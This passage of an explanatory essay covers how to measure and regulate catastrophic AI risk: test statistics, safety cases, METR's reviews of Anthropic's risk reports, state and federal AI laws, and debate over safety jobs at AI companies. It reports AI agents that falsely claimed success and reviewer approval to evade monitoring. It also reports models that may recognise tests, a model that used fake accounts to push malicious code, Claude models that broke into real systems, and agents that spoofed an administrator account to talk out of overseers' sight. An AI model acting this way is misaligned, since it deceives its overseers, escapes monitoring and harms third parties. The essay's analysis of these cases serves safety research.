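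A threshold has the advantage of treating every design alike. A developer could meet it with a current model, a Scientist AI or something nobody has thought of yet. But it is hard to measure whether a system meets it. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks the science of loss-of-control risk has barely begun. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify. A developer who had to produce a number today would have to invent much of it, and a regulator would struggle to tell whether the estimate was honest or chosen to suit the developer.

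Russell could fairly answer that developers who can't estimate a system's risk shouldn't deploy it. That argument is strongest for systems that could do irreversible harm and much weaker for a chatbot that helps with homework, but both may use the same model.

### How many tests would it take?

The most direct way to estimate a failure rate is to run the system many times and count the failures. Suppose a system fails independently in a fraction p of trials. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take the value of p at which this chance drops to 5% as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For small p,

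(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million |

A bound of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million.

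Current agents are a long way from that. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring, for instance by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved its work. Even if Zhang had found no such cases, 8,600 sessions would have shown only that the rate was probably below one in 2,900. Most false reports of success do limited harm, so they don't need to be as rare as meltdowns. But a safety argument can't rely heavily on a monitor that the agent evades in one session out of 50.

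Three million trials is less daunting for software than for aircraft. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described a search of about 481 million transcripts, most of them from tests and training, for cases in which its Claude models had got into other people's computers without permission. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

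Dividing 3 by 481 million would be a mistake, though, because most of the transcripts came from situations where the model had no chance to break into anything, and the search could have missed failures. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents. If reviewers notice only one failure in ten, three million apparently clean trials provide no more evidence than 300,000 trials in which every failure would be noticed, and the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 100,000.

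The arithmetic also gives a rate per trial, while Russell's limit is per year. If a service carries out ten million tasks a year and any of them could cause the catastrophe, the risk per task must be below one in ten trillion to keep the yearly risk below one in a million. Showing that by testing alone would take 30 trillion trials without a catastrophe.

These calculations assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If it recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in them, only 30,000 of three million trials are informative, and the bound rises to one in 10,000. If it misbehaves only when it has an opportunity that no test offers, more tests won't help. Developers usually don't know which of these cases applies. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models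 behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The reason may be better training, or the newer models may have recognised the tests.

Frequent replacement causes a separate problem, because a test result applies only to the version tested. Suppose a model has passed three million trials, and its successor has a one-in-1,000 chance of a new fault that makes it fail 1% of its tasks. That possibility alone adds one in 100,000 to the expected failure rate, ten times the whole allowance. The developer has to repeat the trials or give a good reason to think nothing important has changed. OpenAI couldn't have assumed this about GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor.

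Engineers who build systems that must not fail have long known that testing has these limits. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) want developers to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that matter. A formal proof can provide some of that knowledge where there is an accurate model of the world. Elsewhere, developers have to combine several kinds of evidence in an argument.

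### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the argument that a system is safe enough, so that other people can check it. For a coding agent, the main claim might be that the agent won't delete a customer's records. The argument might be that it can't reach the live database and that a person reviews every change before it takes effect. The evidence would include the list of permissions and the results of attempts to get around them. A reader can then challenge each step separately, perhaps by asking whether the reviewer has time to read every change.

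Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries followed. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had one written in a standard graphical notation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted the idea in their safety policies, and the AI Security Institute has published templates. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that people who write safety cases for frontier AI use the name but leave out much of the method.

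Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of safety cases for AI. Engineers in other industries begin a safety case when they begin the design and revise it until they retire the system. Most work on frontier AI concentrates on the decision to deploy a finished model. The developer tests the model, finds no serious problem and argues from this that release is safe. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where an engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

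Developers have more options if they start the safety case before training. They can still choose to leave out certain biological data, or to avoid a new network design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read. After training, they can mainly add safeguards, restrict the model's use or give it up. A safety case started at deployment therefore tends to favour retrofits, even if its author has no view about the current paradigm.

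Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in the reasoning. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. If a model fails 50 hacking exercises, for example, someone still has to explain why it would also fail at attacks the exercises didn't cover. Definitions of harm are another weak point. If only thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage count as a catastrophe, it isn't clear when a badly specified goal becomes a hazard the developer has to address.

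The worst outcome is what safety engineers call "paper safety", where a company writes a safety case to approve a decision it has already made. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has criticised safety cases for frontier AI on related grounds, and would prefer that developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both could be right, since a company under pressure to release a model may well write a safety case just to justify the release.

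British regulators ask for risks that are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If this rule applied to AI, a company could say that it had no practicable alternative to its current model while Scientist AI is only a theory. If LawZero built a working version that did the same work at twice the cost, the company would have to explain why the extra safety wasn't worth the money.

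ALARP is less helpful for extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of extinction seems infinite, and they suggest ALARP as a way to handle this. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost of preventing it is disproportionate, and ALARP would forbid any system with even a tiny chance of causing it. A regulator would still have to choose an acceptable probability, as Russell does.

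Their own example shows that a sound process can leave a lot unanswered. To reduce the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a developer recognises that pretraining data will contain some dangerous knowledge, trains the model on human ratings, and adds training in which the model reasons about written rules. A responsible person then accepts the remaining risk, but still doesn't know how large it is or whether one trick would defeat both kinds of training.

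### Anthropic's argument and METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to argue that a company's current models are safe enough. Its section on misalignment is organised much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that it would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder or rarer misalignment. If the severe, pervasive kind does exist, Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

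Anthropic doesn't turn these phrases into a single probability. As an invented example, suppose there is a 2% chance of hidden, severe misalignment, a 5% chance that the model could act on it covertly, and a 40% chance that the safeguards then fail. If these are the right figures to multiply, the risk is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.4, or one in 2,500. But a severely misaligned model might have hidden its abilities during testing. If that raises the 5% to 50%, the risk is one in 250. A model can therefore satisfy three reassuring claims and still pose a risk hundreds of times higher than a limit of one in a million.

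Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

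They were much more critical of the argument. They called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have overrated the monitoring, which was one of the main safeguards.

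Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The reviewers would probably have disagreed had they relied only on Anthropic's evidence. They criticised a staff survey for being too small and for counting a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. They accepted the conclusion because METR's own tests, and the absence of public reports of such automation, suggested that the model wasn't capable of it.

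According to these reviews, Anthropic's models passed if the standard is that catastrophe is probably unlikely. They failed Russell's standard, which requires the company to demonstrate that catastrophe is unlikely, because the reviewers reached the company's conclusion partly for reasons the company hadn't established.

It is also getting harder to show that the models' capabilities are limited. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to measure the limits of their abilities. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for models that existed in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early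 warning threshold for automated research.

METR had far more access for the November work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but outsiders have to trust its judgement about the rest.

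Cotra thinks this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can disagree with them and anyone can spot an evaluator who is too friendly to the company. Rival developers could also copy safety methods that work. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a real obstacle to publishing everything, because details about how much AI speeds up research might help a rival speed up its own. Withholding examples of failed monitoring is harder to justify, unless publishing them would teach models or attackers how to evade monitoring.

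### Is safety a property of the model?

Some critics think it is a mistake to ask whether a model is safe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue this in *AI safety is not a model property*, which is mainly about deliberate misuse. For example, an attacker may use a model to write a phishing email that tells the reader to open an attachment before a deadline. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model would have to refuse a lot of ordinary office work to avoid writing any such emails.

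Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, such as email scanners that check links and attachments. They also want evaluators to measure marginal risk, meaning the harm a new model adds to what people could already do without it. They make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they consider their argument weaker for accidents and reward hacking.

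The software engineer Jeffrey Snover extends the argument to AI safety in general. He wrote *AI Safety Is a Category Error* after an MIT workshop on STAMP, a safety engineering method that starts by defining a system and the losses its stakeholders want to avoid. Snover thinks only systems can be safe or unsafe, and an AI model is a component. A hard disk is a dangerous place to keep the only copy of a hospital's records, but the same disk can be part of a reliable system that keeps copies in several cities. Likewise, an AI model that can only answer "hot dog" or "not hot dog" is harmless however intelligent it is, but the same model could kill people if it recommended treatment in an emergency room with no doctor.

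Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion from decades of work on critical software. They would treat the AI as an untrusted component and put external checks around it. When a system has a specific purpose, engineers can list the harms it might cause and work out how reliable each part has to be. That is much harder for a general agent that does whatever its user asks. They think aligning an opaque model is intractable and would rather engineer systems that use AI safely.

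This view counts against both sides of the dispute about designs. A company can't infer from a good alignment score that its agent is safe with a customer's bank account, because the score doesn't cover the permissions, the other software or the people involved. The designers of an ideal system can't certify it for every use either, because an honest Predictor could answer a poisoner's questions accurately, and a safety proof for a warehouse cart doesn't apply to the same cart in a hospital. On this view, a modest system with well-chosen restrictions may be safer in use than a much better model without them.

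The obvious reply is that a capable agent, unlike a failing hard disk, may act outside the system its engineers designed. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the company's testing partner had told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. The models then got into other people's real systems.

Both accounts of these incidents are partly right. The system view attributes them to a configuration error, as Anthropic did when it described them in a letter to Congress as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later backed away from the letter, according to a list of criticisms quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A correct configuration would have prevented the harm. But a less capable model with the same connection couldn't have broken in, and a better-aligned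 one might have noticed that the targets were real and stopped.

Other agents have worked around limits. A group of OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages about their tasks. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes how they created an account that looked like the administrator's by swapping one Latin letter for an almost identical Cyrillic one. Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word suggests human motives and hides other problems, including OpenAI's long delay in disclosing the incident. That objection is fair, but a containment plan still has to deal with the behaviour.

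Snover's hot dog example still works because the system has only two outputs. But companies sell agents that write code, send messages and use other people's websites, and each ability widens the boundary engineers have to defend. External checks are also difficult because, as Bloomfield and Rushby accept, only another AI can check some complicated work. They want that checker to be demonstrably more reliable than the system it monitors, but showing that it is reliable brings back the question about models that the system view was supposed to replace.

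Bloomfield and Rushby worried less about this because in October 2025 they thought AGI was remote and current technology was far from real intelligence. AI has since advanced enough that this is no longer a safe assumption. The sensible course is to assess the model and its surroundings together, with more attention to the model as its abilities and permissions grow. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) takes a step in that direction by assessing the risk from agents as four leading developers use them internally.

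### What the law requires

American law has no threshold like Russell's yet. Three states have passed laws about large frontier developers, and all of them concern what companies must document, report or let others inspect.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report safety incidents within 15 days |
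| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits, which start in 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) is the source for the California and New York requirements. New York's rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. A nonprofit such as LawZero would presumably fall below the revenue limit. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes the Illinois audit rule as the first of its kind in any state.

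A published framework shows what a company has promised, and an audit can show whether it kept those promises. But companies decide how much to promise. If auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, a company with a lax framework could pass more easily than one that promised a lot and fell slightly short. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company needed flexibility.

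Congress is considering stronger measures, though none had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
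- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that it would be clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

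The three state laws and the three bills in Congress set rules for process and evidence but don't prescribe a design. A company could comply with a current model, a Scientist AI or a system with a proof checker, as long as it produced the right documents and passed any evaluation. That neutrality is sensible while nobody knows which design will work, but it leaves the level of proof to whoever carries out the evaluations. Under the MONITOR Act, for example, a regulator would approve most retrofits if it required only that a model improve on its predecessor, and almost nothing if it insisted on Russell's figures.

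The MONITOR Act comes closest to Russell's proposal because the developer would need permission in advance. But approval before release would come too late to prevent some of the most serious incidents so far. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and Claude got into other people's systems during evaluations. To prevent such incidents, a rule would have to apply before a company gives a new model tools and a connection to the outside world, even if the company has no plans to sell the model.

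## Does safety work inside AI companies reduce the danger or prolong it?

Current laws leave most decisions about AI safety to the companies, and therefore to their employees. In the autumn of 2026, some employees resigned publicly, while others explained why they were staying. They disagreed about whether safety work inside a company makes AI less dangerous or mainly helps the company carry on. Three philosophers had already argued that safety measures can increase the expected harm.

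### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher before she falls, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. Someone who knows this shouldn't give her the chalk.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

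- A safety failure is certain to happen. By a failure they mean something like an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The second and third premises are about what to expect on average, so they can be true even if a particular failure happens to be more or less severe than expected.

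Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm from a failure grows with the square of a system's power. Without safety measures, the system fails at power 3 and does 9 units of harm. With them, it reaches power 6, where a failure does 36 units. If it is still certain to fail, the measures have quadrupled the harm. They reduce the expected harm only if they bring the chance of failure below 25% (9/36). This threshold falls as the system becomes more powerful. At power 30, a failure would do 900 units of harm, so the chance of failure would have to be below 1%.

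The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels. Cappelen and colleagues leave open whether it applies to nuclear safety. It doesn't seem to apply to the RBMK repairs, which made those reactors safer without making them more powerful.

### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One comes from optimists, who deny that failure is certain because they expect safety to keep improving. The philosophers answer that making disasters rarer isn't enough, since a longer wait makes the next one worse. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they doubt that it can, partly because every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or equipment. Near-perfect safety also requires ever greater precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage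 without being precise. AI might strengthen the safety measures too, but then the balance between safety and danger would fluctuate, and a single bad period could be disastrous.

Other people accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this mitigation relies on the same fallible people, and that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. Mitigation can also make the timing of failure less predictable, which can increase the expected harm even if the average power at failure stays the same. In the example above, a failure that is sure to happen at power 4 does 16 units of harm. If failure is instead equally likely at power 2 and power 6, the average power is still 4, but the expected harm is (4 + 36)/2 = 20. They accept that some mitigation is worthwhile, such as handles fixed to the cliff, which would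 help the climber get higher but which she could also grab to slow her fall.

Holists, who give the third reply, look beyond the first failure. Some think people will learn from it. Some think the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe. Others think that catastrophe is inevitable, so people may as well prevent smaller disasters before then. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their reasoning applies again to each new climb, that the benefits are too speculative to rely on, and that nobody can be sure a final catastrophe is coming. They add that safety measures might make it come sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts investment, which speeds up development.

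### The weakest premise

The premise that failure is certain is the weakest. Cappelen and colleagues give good reasons to think that safety will never be perfect, but an imperfect system may still never fail on the scale they describe. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of a failure is about 63% over a century, and a failure is nearly certain over several centuries. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 2%. Human fallibility probably sets a limit below which the yearly risk can't fall, but a limit of one in 100,000 would add only about 1% to the total chance of failure over a thousand years.

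People could also stop making AI more powerful. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected that the paper overlooks pausing, the main safety measure that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others want. A pause keeps the climber where she is, so the premise that safety measures lead to a higher fall is false for pausing.

The calculation with 9 and 36 units has another weakness, because it assumes that an early failure ends the climb. After an early failure, AI companies might repair the fault and continue. Let r be the chance that a late failure then happens anyway. Going without safety measures now costs 9 + 36r, so the measures pay if

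36q < 9 + 36r, or q < 0.25 + r.

If r is 40%, the measures are worthwhile as long as they bring the chance of a late failure below 65%, a much easier target than 25%.

OpenAI continued after a short pause following the Hugging Face attack. It then began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. But the attack killed nobody, so it was far smaller than the failures the philosophers have in mind. A disaster with 10,000 deaths would probably bring a much stronger response, though it might not end the race.

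It is harder to dismiss the premise that safety measures postpone failure until AI is stronger. Companies can probably build and sell stronger systems because their safety staff have dealt with the more obvious faults. Much of the practical dispute is about how large this effect is.

### Bengio's letter

On 8 October 2026, Bengio (2026) appealed to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argued that the companies' safety efforts don't slow the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. His complaint is that companies tend to put the release first when safety work gets in the way, which is a weaker claim than that safety work helps them ship models, and closer to the opposite.

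Bengio, who had briefed the UN Security Council the week before, compared the present race with the one he blamed for the failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946, a race "that neither side would step out of first". He rejected the argument that the United States has to get ahead of China and each company's belief that only it will use the technology morally.

The comparison supports his view that a race can defeat a plan that everyone claims to want. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to resign. The American and Soviet governments disagreed about who should give something up first, and it's hard to see how scientists could have settled that by leaving their laboratories.

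Bengio doesn't condemn people who stay, and he concedes that they have far more information and resources to bring about change than the public does. But he asks them to be honest with themselves, and offers his own career as a warning. For years he told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time, because believing this let him continue the work he loved. He says he could no longer believe it after ChatGPT came out.

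The letter is also a recruitment appeal for his own nonprofit, LawZero, so he has an interest in the outcome, though not a financial one like that of a company's shareholders. A more serious problem is that LawZero plans to start by monitoring other companies' models. If its guardrail works, it could also make those models easier to release. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for LawZero may therefore still help Anthropic release its next model.

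### Why Coxon and Benton left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In an interview with Booth (2026), *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he left because AI development was obviously speeding up and wasn't under control. He said many of his colleagues agreed about the risks but saw the race as unavoidable and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. He wants the leading companies to agree, at a minimum, not to accelerate the use of AI to build its successors.

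Coxon's criticism of safety work was fairly limited. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later, for instance by skipping steps in their oversight of models. He thought the safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he didn't call it fake.

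He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to argue that he was trying to raise their value. But his job had been to make models more capable, so when he left, Anthropic lost some capability work and no safety work. His example is therefore a poor guide for someone whose job is to make models safer.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an outside evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. Benton thinks people could build the technical means to slow AI down, and that even holding progress at its present pace might be a win. But there isn't enough political will, and companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could currently face antitrust claims.

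Benton doubts this will appear while outsiders can't see what the most advanced systems are doing. A company could lose control of its models without the public finding out. Benton therefore wants companies to disclose how fast capabilities are growing, report near misses as well as incidents, and let independent assessors check whether they meet minimum safety standards.

Benton argues that independent checks would change the companies' incentives, which safety researchers inside them haven't managed to do. But METR still depends on the companies for access and sometimes for permission to publish, as with its October review of Anthropic's risk report. None of this implies that Benton's former team does harm.

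### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn, and a week later they wrote to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni defend safety work inside companies, provided that those who do it can work openly with outsiders. They argue that safety staff see new risks before anyone else but need outside experts to work out what to do about them.

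Their jobs illustrate this. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators depended on people inside OpenAI for their evidence. Mikita Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's promise, made on 12 September, to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. As long as safety relies on monitoring, they wanted the company to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, because they worried that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak.

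OpenAI and the researchers disagree about what happened. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company denies dismissing them for raising concerns. In their letter, the researchers deny leaking information about less monitorable model designs to the press and say they dealt with outside organisations only as their jobs required. They also say that Wang, who had asked to have her access to an executive's inbox removed, opened a sensitive email there by accident and reported it within minutes.

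Whichever account is right, the dismissals show how fragile this kind of inside work is, since Korbak could help METR only while OpenAI allowed it. A company that values outside scrutiny can restrict it a month later, and staff who are unsure of the limits will probably share less than the rules permit.

### The case for staying

Joe Carlsmith has published one of the fullest cases for working at a frontier company. He left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character and constitution. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he estimates a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He would support the right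 kind of global ban on developing it until people understand much better how to do so safely.

Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway because, according to a summary of his post, working inside a frontier company might currently be his highest-impact way to improve AI safety. There is some evidence that work on Claude's constitution matters, since training on documents about it helped reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests. Only Anthropic can train Claude on a better constitution, though an outsider could propose one.

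Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, has argued that Anthropic leaving the race would achieve little. He thinks many of its competitors don't want to slow down and would welcome a better chance to win and to recruit. He also argues that a company that stays at the frontier can develop cheap safety measures that its rivals might copy. In an interview that a commenter quoted under Carlsmith's post, Karnofsky said he would personally want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on.

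The argument about cheap safety measures is sound but limited. The argument about competitors is less convincing, because every company can make it about the others. If they all do, they all have a reason to continue, even though they might all prefer to slow down together.

Two of Coxon's former colleagues stayed at Anthropic and publicly agreed with much of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believes the company is trying its best, but wrote that it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, described the existing plan as making AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors. He does this work in the hope of reducing the chance of extinction, and he signed an open letter meant to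 help the industry slow down.

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic are more confident. Nolan reports that they see no inherent conflict between safety and capability, because more powerful models also seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. They admit that the consequences can be worse when these models do go wrong, as Cappelen and colleagues assume. Anthropic says it will put safety before speed when the two conflict, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). That promise is less reassuring because the company abandoned a unilateral commitment in its safety policy in February, as The Next Web notes.

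Owning shares in the company complicates an employee's decision to stay. Carlsmith accepted shares in Anthropic and acknowledged that they create a conflict of interest, because a decision in favour of safety could cost him a lot of money. One reader thought that people who assess whether training is safe should never have such a conflict. An Anthropic employee replied that shares had hardly any influence compared with a secure, high-status job and the opinions of colleagues. If so, refusing shares wouldn't remove most of the bias. Staff would reduce it more by writing down in advance what would make them leave and showing this to somebody outside the company.

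### Safer models, easier releases and better information

People who argue about safety jobs at AI companies often don't distinguish between three effects of the work. It can make a given model less dangerous, make the model easier to release, and give regulators and the public information they wouldn't otherwise have. A single project can do all three, and a person who leaves may reduce one effect while increasing another.

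There is fairly good evidence that safety work inside companies makes individual models safer, including the results with o3 and Claude. Most of this work needs access to the model and a lot of computing power. If the researchers had all left, companies would probably have released more dangerous models rather than releasing fewer models.

In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025), the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that solving some safety problems can hasten the release of a model that still has others. A problem is legible if company leaders and officials can understand it and are unlikely to allow a release until somebody solves it. Leaders may not notice more obscure problems before they release a model. Solving a legible problem therefore removes the reason for delay, and the model comes out sooner with its obscure problems intact. Dai concludes that work on highly legible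 problems may have little value, or even do harm.

Dai's argument depends on leaders holding back a model with a visible fault. If they would release it anyway, fixing the fault reduces harm without bringing the release forward. So the argument is strongest at careful companies and weakest at reckless ones, where a safety researcher has less influence over the release but can still make the model less harmful.

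Whether inside work reduces total risk depends on the size of both effects. Suppose it cuts the risk from each released model by a share s, and lets the company release a share g more models. If the risks are small, the total risk is multiplied by

(1 − s)(1 + g).

If s is 30% and g is 20%, total risk falls by 16%. If s stays at 30% but g is 50%, total risk rises by 5%. The break-even point is g = s/(1 − s), or about 43% when s is 30%. Nobody has measured g for a real company, and measuring it would be hard because nobody can observe which models a company would have released without its safety staff.

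The value of g can also be negative. OpenAI's own tests led it to abandon the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Whether safety work speeds up or slows down releases depends partly on the kind of work. Developing a better test for deception may stop a release, while training the deception away may allow it to go ahead. If the training only hides the deception from the test, the company can release the model more easily even though it is no safer for the public.

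Researchers can inform the public whether they leave AI companies or stay. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that attention to AI risk surged, helped by company chief executives who were calling for a slowdown. But Hubinger's comment was striking because he still worked at Anthropic. In July, before either of them spoke, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

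In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks Coxon acted sincerely but that many people at frontier companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch in ways that distort their forecasts. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and would rather debate disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Hubinger's figure isn't unique to Anthropic, though. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. All of these numbers are guesses, and an employee's guess isn't necessarily better than an outsider's.

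Insiders are much more useful when they report facts, such as what an agent did, how long the company took to notice, and which monitoring failed. A person who resigns can describe only what they saw before leaving, and that knowledge soon goes out of date when companies release several models a year. Someone who stays can keep reporting, but only with the company's permission or at the risk of dismissal. Benton's proposals for compulsory disclosure would reduce the reliance on individual employees, because a company would have to report a serious incident even if no one inside was willing to speak.

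The case for staying is therefore stronger for someone in Korbak's former job, who helps outside investigators get evidence, than for someone whose results stay secret and mainly help clear the next model for sale. It is weakest for people who make the models more powerful, as Coxon did.
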